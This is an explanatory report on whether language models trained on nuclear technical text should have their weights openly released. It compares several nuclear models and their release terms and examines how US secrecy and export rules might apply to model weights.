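# Whether language models trained on nuclear technical text should be openly released

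## What nuclear text corpora are and what releasing a model means

A nuclear corpus is a collection of nuclear technical text, such as research reports, theses, journal abstracts and regulatory filings. A nuclear language model is a language model trained on such a corpus. Research institutes, national laboratories and companies build these models to search old documents, sort papers by subject and answer engineers' questions. Once a model works, its makers have to decide who else may have its weights, the file of learned numbers that is the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

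The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has released one language model openly and kept a later one internal. Its staff trained the open model, AtomicGPT, on public material, including glossaries, academic papers and an online encyclopedia. Anyone can download the weights from KAERI's *AtomicGPT-Qwen2.5-7B* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *KAERI-GPT* (Yeom and Yu, 2026) describes the later model, whose training data also included about 4,000 of the institute's internal technical reports. Yeom and Yu did all the training on secured local machines, and the model now runs as a chatbot on the institute's intranet.

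Both models went through the same two stages of training, but they started from different base models and used different text. KAERI's security rules forbid staff to send internal information to outside cloud services, so they may not use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude directly. Such a rule plainly covers an internal report, but it is less clear whether it should also cover the weights of a model trained on that report. Much of the disagreement over releasing nuclear models is about this question.

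### Why nuclear text is dual-use

Dual-use knowledge has both civil and military applications. In the nuclear field, these overlap in the fuel cycle, the chain of industrial steps that takes uranium from the mine to the reactor and then to disposal or recycling. Some of these steps can also produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a weapon needs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, keeps a reference work on this overlap called the Physical Model, which is a set of documents rather than an AI model. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) describes it as the safeguards department's encyclopedia of the fuel cycle. Analysts use it to check whether a state's activities fit its declarations and to work out the ways a state could use the cycle to acquire weapons material.

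Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool*, list its volumes:

- mining and milling
- conversion
- enrichment of uranium
- fuel fabrication
- nuclear reactors
- deuterium and heavy water production
- reprocessing of irradiated fuel
- spent fuel management
- radioactive waste management
- hot cell operations at research centres (a hot cell is a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material)
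- development of nuclear explosive devices, a title with no date or page count beside it

Every title but the last names work done in civil programmes, but some stages raise more concern than others. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy organisation, calls collecting enough fissile material the most difficult step for a would-be proliferator, which is why enrichment and reprocessing attract so much attention.

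Subject matter alone is a poor guide to sensitivity. In *NUKELM*, Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues (2021) used the top level of the Physical Model to sort research abstracts from a US Department of Energy database. Of 198,564 abstracts, 23,268 (about 12%) fell under subjects related to the fuel cycle. That label covers waste management and general reactor studies as well as nuclear fuels, so it indicates relevance to the fuel cycle rather than danger. Burke and colleagues also point out that using or transferring nuclear technology is not a sign of bad intent.

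The level of detail matters too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, publishes its lists of controlled items, but according to Versino and colleagues, it keeps the handbooks that describe those items more fully for its own use. Only the IAEA's safeguards department has access to the Physical Model, although its table of contents has been published.

### Four kinds of nuclear text

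Sorting a corpus by who may read and reuse each document is more practical. The US Department of Energy's scheme is convenient because a single body, its Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), collects around 50,000 items of research output a year, from freely available papers to classified reports. The labels below are American, but the categories apply reasonably well to other countries.

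**Published text** is open to any reader. OSTI's *STIP and STI Definitions* page uses the term "unclassified unlimited" for it. Burke and colleagues, for example, used nearly two million published abstracts from more than 70 years of government research.

**Copyrighted or proprietary text** may be just as easy to find, but someone owns it. The final version of a journal article, for example, belongs to its publisher. The author's accepted manuscript has the same content without the publisher's formatting, so two files with identical physics can come with different rights. Company trade secrets are harder to classify because they are private property, but OSTI treats them as controlled information once a company hands them to the government under contract.

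The law limits who may receive **unclassified but controlled text**. OSTI's *Handling/Access Restriction Markings in STI Products* page lists as one example unclassified information on the propulsion plants of nuclear-powered naval ships, which may not go to the public or to foreign nationals outside the naval reactors programme. Export law also applies to this kind of text. The Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance* page states that the duty to comply is the same for sharing information as for shipping a physical item.

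**Classified text** includes Restricted Data, the US legal category for secret information on nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy. A report on weapon design is one example.

These boundaries are harder to apply in a real archive. OSTI's *Classified and UCNI* page explains that a declassified document is not automatically public, because other exemptions from disclosure may still apply. Some old reports carry markings from earlier rules, and the originating site may have to review and re-mark them when somebody requests a copy. Nuclear corpora rely heavily on old reports. *NukeBERT* (Jain, Meenachi and Venkatraman, 2020) drew on 7,000 internal reports, theses and papers from India's Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research, a substantial portion of which were very old, including some scans.

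The Korean and Indian teams both describe their reports as "internal", which also leaves it unclear whether they are sensitive. An internal report may contain a supplier's data or export-controlled detail, or it may contain nothing sensitive and simply never have been sent to a publisher. Someone has to check the reports before they are used for training, because one restricted document among thousands may put the release of the whole model in doubt.

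### How a corpus becomes a model

Developers of nuclear models usually start with a base model, a general-purpose model that someone else has trained on a very large body of ordinary text. They then train it further on raw nuclear text, which is called continued pre-training. The training software hides a word, or stops before the next one, and the model guesses the missing word. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right word more likely, and repeats the process many times across the corpus.

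Developers start from a base model because the field is small. Jain and colleagues extracted about eight million words from their 7,000 documents and judged it infeasible to train a model from scratch on so little text. BERT, their base model, was trained on 3.3 billion words. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) reports a small model that picked up nuclear phrases but wrote text of limited coherence, and proposes continued pre-training of an existing model as a next step.

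To show what the extra training does, Burke and colleagues hid the word "water" in an encyclopedia sentence about a power reactor that uses heavy water. A general-purpose base model ranked "metal" first, with a probability of 25%, and gave "water" 13%. After continued pre-training on the government abstracts, the same model gave "water" over 95%. A larger base model had already given "water" 95% before the extra training, which raised this to 99.6%. Some of what a nuclear model can do therefore comes from its base model, which in this case anyone could already download. The effect of releasing the nuclear version depends on the difference between the two.

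That experiment used encoder models, which don't write answers but turn text into numbers that other software can use for search or classification. Burke and colleagues built theirs, NukeLM, to sort research papers. Jain and colleagues' NukeBERT can pick out the answer to a question from a passage it is given. Generative models, such as AtomicGPT and KAERI-GPT, write text in reply to a prompt. After continued pre-training, both of these went through instruction tuning, a further round of training on questions and answers. An encoder may help a user find the right document, but a generative model can also explain, combine and rephrase information, so most of the concern about misuse is about generative models.

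A chatbot can also use a corpus without being trained on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up the documents closest to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The documents stay in a database, where the owner can correct or delete them. Continued pre-training spreads each document's influence across the model's weights, so deleting the original file afterwards does not change the finished model.

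### What there is to release

"Releasing a model" can mean publishing any of several things a project produces. Jain and colleagues promised to release four items: their corpus, a set of over 700 expert-written questions and answers, their code and the weights. An institute can publish any one of these without the others. A benchmark, or set of test questions, is often the easiest to share. Yeom and Yu tested KAERI-GPT on 328 public questions, so outsiders can test other models on the same questions even though they cannot obtain KAERI-GPT itself. Data can also be published without a model, as on Idaho National Laboratory's Nuclear Research Data Search site, a gateway to public research data.

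An institute can also offer a hosted service, in which users send questions to a model on someone else's server and never receive the weights. *Development of a Versatile Large Language Model Platform by KAERI* (Jo, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes three such services at one institute. The first runs on the internal network and handles confidential documents. The second is for staff working with non-sensitive material and can pass their questions to commercial models. The third is a public chatbot that combines a commercial model with retrieval from nuclear documents.

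Release arrangements range from closed to open. Controlled access means that someone decides who may use the model or the corpus, for example through a monitored service or by providing copies on request.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal network only | Nothing | Change, monitor or withdraw the model |
| Hosted service | Answers | Refuse users, keep logs, shut the service down |
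| Copies on request | Weights, corpus or both, after approval | Choose the recipients, but not watch what they do |
| Open weights with conditions on use | Weights | Object to a breach of the licence, if it learns of one |
| Open weights under a permissive licence | Weights | Very little |
| Open source | Weights, code and a full account of the training data | Very little |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that this label overstates how transparent such releases are, because nobody can rebuild a model without its training code and data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, applies the term to AI more strictly. Version 1.0 of its AI definition requires developers to provide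 the parameters, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Under the definition, a developer may hold back training text that it cannot share if it describes the text completely, including where it came from and how the developer selected it. A nuclear institute could in principle meet that test with a partly closed corpus, but it might be unable to publish a full description of controlled reports. Releasing open weights requires much less, only that anyone may download the file, whatever the licence and whether or not the training data is available.

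Releasing a model's weights also cannot be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw an open one. They wrote about the most capable general-purpose models, and some of the dangers they discuss may not apply to a small nuclear model, but release is irreversible for any model because the files can be copied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of risk from released weights as international and irreversible. KAERI could change its mind and publish KAERI-GPT next year. If a reviewer then found a controlled document in the training text, the institute could take down the page and train a replacement, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

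There are broadly three positions on what institutes should do. Supporters of open release think institutes should publish nuclear models, and where possible their corpora, for anyone to use, check and improve. Supporters of withholding think weights trained on nuclear text should stay inside the institution that made them. Supporters of controlled access would let outsiders use the models, but only on enforceable terms.

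## Which nuclear language models have been released, and on what terms

Institutes and companies have tried most of the possible release arrangements, from releasing open weights to keeping a model on an internal network. This section covers only models whose makers have described them publicly, the earliest of which dates from 2020.

### Internal reports and a promised release

Jain and colleagues trained NukeBERT in 2020 on documents from the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research, many of them about fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume. The release they promised included the corpus, so it would have given outsiders text from internal reports.

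The corpus contains much less than the original documents. The team extracted the words with character-recognition software, then deleted mathematical formulas, citations, the last two pages of each document and about 20,000 lines in other languages. About eight million words remained, or roughly 1,100 per document, although some reports ran to thousands of pages. Publishing the corpus would disclose less than publishing the reports, but a sensitive fact in an ordinary sentence could still survive the cleaning.

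The team ran character recognition and training on Google's cloud, and the centre's experts wrote test questions in shared Google documents. KAERI's rules would forbid handling internal information this way. The Indian team probably did not regard its documents as secret, even though it described many as internal.

BERT splits words that are not in its vocabulary into fragments, so "carbide" becomes "car", "bid" and "e". Before training, nuclear experts reviewed the badly split words and chose 429 terms, which the team put into unused places in the vocabulary. Continued pre-training then took about 54 hours on a single Google AI chip.

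The experts wrote 612 questions on 181 paragraphs, and the team kept 76 of the questions to test NukeBERT against ordinary BERT. Each model had to pick out the answer from the paragraph. NukeBERT's answers matched the expert's exactly 88.31% of the time, compared with 83.11% for BERT. On F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, NukeBERT scored 93.87 and BERT scored 92.66.

These gains are weak evidence that the internal reports helped. Five percentage points on 76 questions is about four questions. Jain and colleagues also trained NukeBERT on the other 536 nuclear questions before the test, and they describe no such training for ordinary BERT, so some of the improvement may have come from those questions.

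It is unclear how much of the promised release took place. A year later, Burke and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the model was publicly available, and that the dataset had no standard open-source licence. In September 2025, Jain and colleagues' project page still listed the data and weights as forthcoming and the paper as under review. The page has a link to code and an email address for questions. Jain and colleagues give no reason there for the delay, which may have nothing to do with security, since academic projects often lapse when a student moves on.

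### Public abstracts and weights on request

Burke and colleagues built NukeLM at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, with money from the government office that funds research on preventing nuclear proliferation. They thought the IAEA could use it to sort papers when collecting information on national nuclear programmes.

The team continued pre-training three base models on about 1.5 million abstracts from OSTI's database and kept the remaining 20% for later training and testing. They named the best of the three NukeLM. It started from RoBERTa Large, a general-purpose encoder.

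The first measure was the loss on hidden words. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word, so a lower loss is better. Continued pre-training on nuclear text reduced the loss of the large version of RoBERTa from 1.13 to 0.95, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct word rose from about 32% to 39%. A smaller version improved from 1.39 to 1.11, slightly better than the large version without nuclear training.

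The gains were smaller on the sorting tasks for which the team built the model. The team scored these tasks by F1, which combines the share of selected abstracts that belonged in a category with the share of that category's abstracts that the model found. F1 rose from 0.786 to 0.815 for deciding whether an abstract concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, and from 0.701 to 0.717 for choosing among all of OSTI's subject categories. Burke and colleagues call the fuel-cycle gains minor, and they did not repeat the training runs to check how much the scores vary by chance. They found that the nuclear model's advantage was generally larger when there were fewer labelled abstracts to train on, which matters to an office that can label only a few hundred documents.

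Anyone can download the NukeLM code under a permissive licence that requires users to keep the copyright notice. In the code repository, Burke and colleagues ask anyone who wants the weights to email the laboratory with their name and institution. The repository lists no grounds for refusal and no conditions on how recipients may use the weights.

This arrangement lets the laboratory know who has the model, but it does little to limit who could have a similar one. The abstracts are public, the base model is free to download, and the repository includes the training commands. A competent team with enough computing power could produce something close to NukeLM without emailing to request it.

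### Regulatory filings and a members' assistant

Atomic Canyon, a California start-up, made its FERMI nuclear models fully downloadable. It developed them with the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, where staff spend an estimated 15,000 hours a year looking for documents. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, the company trained the models on ADAMS, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's document database. ADAMS holds more than three million documents and about 53 million pages on the history of every US reactor since 1980.

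With that much text, Atomic Canyon could train a nuclear encoder from scratch, with its own vocabulary, which Jain and colleagues had judged infeasible. The US Department of Energy gave it 20,000 hours of processor time on the Frontier supercomputer. The company then trained the encoder for search on a general public collection of questions and passages.

Atomic Canyon's model page for *fermi-1024* compares two FERMI models with SPLADE, a general-purpose search model of the same type. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right documents appear nearer the top of a model's first ten results. If a question has only one right document, a model scores 1 for ranking it first and 0.63 for ranking it second.

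| Model | FermiBench (nuclear) | MS MARCO (general) | BEIR, selected sets (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fermi-512 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| fermi-1024 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| SPLADE | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The FERMI models did better on nuclear documents and about the same on general ones, which is consistent with the nuclear training being responsible. Atomic Canyon wrote FermiBench because no nuclear search test existed, so the nuclear result depends on the developer's own questions. The company released its testing software so that others could reproduce the figures. The fermi-1024 model scored slightly lower than fermi-512, but it can process passages twice as long, which halves the number of entries in a search index.

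Atomic Canyon published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the company wanted anyone building nuclear AI to be able to use models made with the regulator's data and the government's computers. The laboratory calls the models open source and available to anyone in the nuclear industry. The licence and the public download page also make them available to people outside the industry.

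Atomic Canyon's products have narrower terms. Neutron Enterprise, a version of its software, runs behind the Diablo Canyon plant's firewall, with export-control procedures. It searches the plant's own databases, which contain about two billion pages, nearly 40 times as many as ADAMS. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company used what it learned there to refine the FERMI models, and that the project led to an assistant for the whole industry.

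Atomic Canyon developed this assistant, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), with help from industry organisations including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Energy Institute, and launched it in August 2026. It is open to commercial plants that belong to these organisations, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). A student in another country can therefore download the FERMI search models but cannot use NIVA.

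Much of the difference comes from the documents. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) describes the knowledge plants have built up over decades, including operating experience, technical research and regulatory guidance. The guidance is largely public, but a plant's operating records usually are not. By selling access to a service, the company can search both kinds of text without distributing either.

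Services of this kind have spread quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and most had accepted. These figures cover AI in plant operations generally, not NIVA alone.

### An open and a closed model from one institute

The two South Korean projects make the best comparison because the same two researchers worked on both. AtomicGPT's text came from public sources: 5,886 entries from a glossary of nuclear terms, 709 from a regulatory glossary, 2,152 academic papers, 335 technical presentations and 697 articles from Atomic Wiki, an online encyclopedia run at Seoul National University. Yeom and Yu report in *Development and Deployment of AtomicGPT, a nuclear domain specific LLM* (2026) that they removed duplicates, had experts review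 the material and enlarged it by translating between Korean and English. The final set contained about 50 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

AtomicGPT is a family of models built on different base models, and each version's licence depends on its base. The version based on Alibaba's Qwen has the Apache 2.0 licence. Two versions, which appeared in January and November 2025, are based on Google's Gemma models and carry Google's licence, according to Featherless' *AtomicGPT-gemma2-9B* (2025) and *AtomicGPT-gemma3-27b* (2025). Another uses Meta's Llama 3.1 and its licence, according to Featherless' *llama-3.1-Korean-AtomicGPT-Bllossom-8B*. Unlike Apache 2.0, the Gemma and Llama licences restrict some uses. The nuclear text all came from public sources, and the differences in licence do not indicate how sensitive it is.

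KAERI also runs AtomicGPT on its closed network. An institute can publish a model's weights and still keep its staff's questions private, because the public and internal copies are not connected.

For KAERI-GPT, Yeom and Yu used the same kinds of public text and added the internal reports. They tested both projects' models on the same 328 questions. The 100 multiple-choice questions came from South Korea's nuclear engineer licence examination, and the 100 short-answer questions came from NuclearQA, a US benchmark. The other 128 came from Atomic Wiki and required descriptive answers, which another AI model, GPT-4o, marked from 1 to 10. A human expert who checked 50 of AtomicGPT's answers agreed with GPT-4o's marks more than 80% of the time.

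The table combines these results with those on the page for the largest open version, KAERI's *AtomicGPT-gemma3-27b*. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Added nuclear text | Multiple choice (0–100) | Short answer (F1, %) | Descriptive (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 28 | 15.37 | 3.67 |
| AtomicGPT-Qwen2.5-7B | Public | 37 | 18.08 | 3.94 |
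| Gemma2-9B | None | 23 | 12.16 | 3.65 |
| AtomicGPT-Gemma2-9B | Public | 40 | 27.44 | 4.67 |
| Gemma3-27B | None | 35 | 22.49 | 5.23 |
| AtomicGPT-Gemma3-27B | Public | 49 | 33.78 | 7.14 |
| Exaone4-32B | None | 46 | 29.83 | 7.53 |
| KAERI-GPT (from Exaone4-32B) | Public and internal | 56 | 34.50 | 8.21 |
| GPT-4 | None | 48 | 31.29 | 7.70 |

KAERI-GPT has the highest score in every column, but the table does not show how much the internal reports contributed. Comparing it with AtomicGPT does not show this either, because the two have different base models. KAERI-GPT's base model, Exaone4-32B, scored 46 on the multiple-choice questions before any training on nuclear text, which is higher than the two smaller AtomicGPT models scored after training.

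Yeom and Yu argue that KAERI-GPT's gain over Exaone4-32B, a model of the same size, probably comes from the institute's data and training. But KAERI-GPT also received the public corpus and a round of instruction tuning, and either could have raised its scores. In their work on AtomicGPT, Yeom and Yu had found that continued pre-training alone improved multiple-choice results, while instruction tuning alone did more for descriptive answers.

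The largest AtomicGPT model, trained only on public text, gained 14 points over its base on multiple choice and 11.3 on short answers. KAERI-GPT gained 10 and 4.7. Public text isn't necessarily better training data, since AtomicGPT's Gemma base started lower and had more room to improve. Still, large gains on this test clearly do not require internal reports. On short answers, the open AtomicGPT model finished less than one point behind the closed KAERI-GPT.

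The test's questions are all public, so they are a poor way to find out what a model has learned from unpublished reports. The descriptive questions also come from the same website as 697 of the training articles, which may have given the Korean models an advantage over GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so beating it is weak evidence of how these models compare with current ones.

Yeom and Yu plan to train Exaone4-32B once on the public corpus and once on the public and internal text together, with all other settings the same. The difference between the two scores would show what the internal reports added, at least on this test. The smaller the difference, the less performance KAERI would give up by publishing a version trained only on public text.

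### Other models

South Korea has at least one more open-weight nuclear model. In 2025, an account in the name of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), the technical body for nuclear safety regulation, posted a Korean and English chat model called ATOMIS. KINS's *ATOMIS* download page offers 14 weight files, about 66 gigabytes in all, under the Gemma licence. For a regulator's model, the important question is whether the training text included confidential submissions from plant operators, and nobody can tell that from the weight files.

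Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, instead kept a small model in-house. This model, mentioned earlier, picked up nuclear phrases but wrote with limited coherence. A Dalhousie University thesis, *Training and Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describes the wider work behind it, including the training of a secure model from scratch. The thesis also reports that general-purpose models made factual errors on nuclear topics and became significantly more reliable with retrieval. A utility that mainly wants accurate answers may therefore not need to train a model, and retrieval produces no new weights to release.

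Other companies have built models or services for particular users. Engineers at the French firm Assystem introduced *CurieLM* (2024), a language model for tasks such as safety assessments and requirements analysis. Asia Business Daily's *K-AI Applied to Semiconductor, Nuclear Power, and Agricultural Sites* reports that in 2026 the South Korean company Naver Cloud built a generative AI platform with the plant operator Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, using Naver's own model.

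To build NPP-GPT, also from 2026, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences adapted a language model to forecast a nuclear plant's operating parameters from numerical readings. Despite its name, it was not trained on nuclear documents, though releasing it would raise questions about plant data.

In the United States, Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory plan to publish a set of tests for nuclear AI systems, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

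### How the training text relates to the release terms

Developers have mostly published weights when they trained on public text, as with FERMI and AtomicGPT, and kept models private when they used internal text, as with KAERI-GPT. Of the projects covered here, only NukeBERT's developers promised to publish weights trained on a large body of internal reports, and five years later it was still unclear whether they had. There is therefore no well-documented case of open weights trained on internal nuclear reports.

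NukeLM was trained on public text, but its weights are not openly released. Like FERMI, it is an encoder trained on US government documents, and if anything its abstracts contain less detail than FERMI's regulatory files. Yet the national laboratory that developed NukeLM asks for an email from anyone who wants the weights, while the start-up that developed FERMI does not. The two developers had different reasons to release their models. A company gains customers when others build on its models, while a laboratory with a non-proliferation mission may want to know who its users are.

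With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much a model's release terms depend on its training text and how much on the institution that built it. KAERI is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the same institute trained models on different text. But Yeom and Yu built KAERI-GPT for internal use from the start and do not discuss publishing its weights, so their paper does not show that anyone at KAERI examined the finished model and judged it too sensitive to release.

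The table sets out the main cases. The results come from different tests, so they cannot be compared between rows.

| Model | Training text | Reported result | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| NukeBERT (2020) | 7,000 internal reports, theses and papers; 8 million words | Exact answers: 83.11% to 88.31% | Corpus and weights promised; availability unclear |
| NukeLM (2021) | About 1.5 million public abstracts | Loss: 1.13 to 0.95 | Code; weights on emailed request |
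| FERMI (2024) | 53 million pages of US regulatory files | Nuclear search: up to 0.74, against 0.64 for a general model | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| AtomicGPT (2025) | Public glossaries, papers and encyclopedia; about 50 million tokens | Multiple choice, largest version: 35 to 49 | Open weights; licence depends on the base model |
| Ontario Power Generation's model (2025) | Nuclear text, trained from scratch | Nuclear phrases, limited coherence | No weights; in-house model |
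| KAERI-GPT (2026) | Public text and about 4,000 internal reports | Multiple choice: 46 to 56 | No weights; intranet only |
| NIVA (2026) | Builds on refined FERMI models | No comparable score | A service for member plants |

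## What secrecy and export law already decides

Secrecy and export law already prohibit developers from releasing some models. In the United States, the strictest rules cover secret information on weapons and nuclear materials. Less strict rules cover sensitive unclassified text and exports of nuclear technology. Officials wrote nearly all of these rules for documents and people, so it is often unclear how they apply to model weights.

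### Restricted Data

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the current Act of 1954. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes an early draft of the 1946 law that left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found the two too hard to separate, and the final version controlled nearly everything about atomic energy.

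The definition is still very broad. As well as weapons, it covers producing special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) and using that material to produce energy, as an ordinary power station does. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, the Department of Energy's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes only data that the department has declassified or moved to another category. Most nuclear corpora would be secret if the department had never declassified anything.

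The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists the presumptions officials start from. They presume that basic science, general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear materials, and information on civil power reactors and their fuel cycle, apart from enrichment technology, are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs, critical steps in producing nuclear materials, and special features of naval reactors are Restricted Data.

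Before classifying new information, the director of the department's classification office must also find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director considers how widely known the information is, whether it would significantly help an adversary and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information. The glossaries used to train AtomicGPT and the reactor files used to train FERMI are mostly far from what could be classified, while an archive that includes enrichment research is much closer.

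Restricted Data, as Quist explains, is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no connection with the government. In theory, a physicist working alone from textbooks could produce information that the physicist is not allowed to share. Other government information becomes secret when an official decides that it should be.

The department's current rule is hard to reconcile with this doctrine. The rule presumes that new information meeting the definition is secret until the director decides. But only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private person generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the department must publish a notice. A company that trained a model with its own money could argue that nothing in it is Restricted Data until that happens. The department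 could reply that the Act's definition has no such condition.

### The Progressive case

The main test of the doctrine came in 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*. The journalist Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and government employees and collected public material for an article on the hydrogen bomb, which *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish. The Department of Energy sued to block publication. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, recounts that the government conceded the science was publicly available but argued that the article would disclose certain concepts together for the first time.

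Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide. Other writers then published similar information, and the government dropped the case in September 1979, before an appeals court ruled. The magazine printed the article that November.

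In this case, one federal judge was willing to apply the Act to a private author who used public sources, but the constitutionality of the born-secret doctrine was not settled. Other courts do not have to follow a district court's decision, and this one carries even less weight because it was a temporary order in a case that never reached trial.

### Whether a model could be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that the same reasoning could apply to AI. If a model wrote instructions for a nuclear weapon, its answer might communicate Restricted Data even if every fact came from a public source. They think there is a high chance that a court would find a violation.

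The argument that weights can be secret depends on how the developer releases the model. The operator of a hosted model can filter its answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter would be secret. Nobody can reliably filter a model once outsiders have the weights. If users could retrieve nuclear secrets from such a model, its weights, or the part of them that holds the information, might be secret from the moment training put the information there. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation that is about to happen, so the government could act before a release.

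A criminal case would also depend on the developer's state of mind. The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren largely assumed this state of mind once the government had shown that the article could do harm. They add that AI companies have publicly warned that their models may pose nuclear risks, which a prosecutor could use as evidence. An institute that had trained a search model on public glossaries, with no sign of danger, would be much harder to prosecute.

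The First Amendment's protection of free speech is another obstacle, because US courts presume that an order stopping publication in advance is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren treated his own case differently because the Pentagon Papers were historical rather than technical, and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically authorised an injunction in his case. A higher court might have disagreed with him.

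It is also uncertain whether weights count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a file of weights that way, so a court could treat it more like a machine. But people publish weights so that others can study and build on them, which is close to the court's reason for protecting code.

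The born-secret argument is weak for the nuclear models released so far. Even the largest AtomicGPT model got about half of its licensing-exam questions wrong, which does not suggest that it can deduce weapons secrets from encyclopedia entries. The argument is more serious for a much stronger base model trained on the same corpus, because that model might work out things its sources never stated together.

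Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool, since Morland worked out the hydrogen bomb's basic design without AI. They still want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process for checking models before release. The largest AI companies can talk to officials privately, but smaller developers usually can't. States may not be able to set such rules themselves, because a court could find that the federal Act displaces state laws on nuclear information.

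### Classification by compilation

A corpus can be secret even if every document in it is unclassified. The department's entry in the Code of Federal Regulations describes two ways this can happen. In classification by association, two or more unclassified facts produce a classified statement when someone combines them in a specific way. In classification by compilation, a large number of often similar items become sensitive because of their selection, arrangement or completeness. A person trained to classify documents can apply either test, but the director decides on any compilation that no official guide covers.

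A training corpus can fit the description of a compilation quite well, because its makers choose the documents, remove duplicates and try to leave nothing important out. Focus probably matters more than size. The 1.5 million abstracts used to train NukeLM covered energy research of every kind, while a few hundred papers on one enrichment method would be a far more deliberate selection.

It is harder to say whether weights are a compilation, but the rule's definitions are broad enough to include them. "Matter" covers electronic data in any form, and classified matter is anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. A model could therefore be classified matter because of what its answers reveal, even if nobody could find a document in its weights.

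Training does not preserve a collection's selection, arrangement or completeness. The model retains some facts, loses others and mixes the rest with what the base model already contained. If it then joined two facts in an answer, "association" would describe the result better than "compilation". The answer would be the classified statement, and the status of the weights would still be unclear.

The review procedure does not suit model weights. Anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data must first submit it to the Department of Energy for review. When members of the public request a classified document, reviewers read it line by line, which they cannot do with a model's billions of weights. They could read the training text or test a sample of the model's answers, but either method could miss something. Officials also never mark the individual parts of a compilation,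 so a developer might learn that a corpus was classified without learning what to remove.

Developers outside the government would struggle to do this check themselves. The department shares its classification guides only with people who need them. Anyone with access to Restricted Data must also avoid confirming whether something in the open literature is secret, because a comment could do more damage than the original disclosure. Unauthorised publication does not declassify information, so even a corpus of published text may need a review. Trained staff at a national laboratory may realise this, but a start-up using the same text may not.

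The Department of Energy's guidance *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires staff to follow the markings and security controls on any data they use to train a model. Access to the model must match the sensitivity of the data. Staff who are unsure about a document must consult a classification expert before entering it. If a model's output contains controlled information, they must treat it as a data spill.

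Under these requirements, a model trained on controlled reports should be about as hard to obtain as the reports. But the policy has no test for a model trained on thousands of individually harmless documents. It also exempts basic and applied research, which may include the projects most likely to produce new nuclear models. Contractors, who run most of the national laboratories, largely remain under older rules.

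The rules are clearer for weapon data. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) allows it only on networks that limit each item to people who are cleared for it and need it for their work. That would make even an internal model difficult to run, because training mixes many reports into one set of weights, which makes it hard to limit each user to the data they may see.

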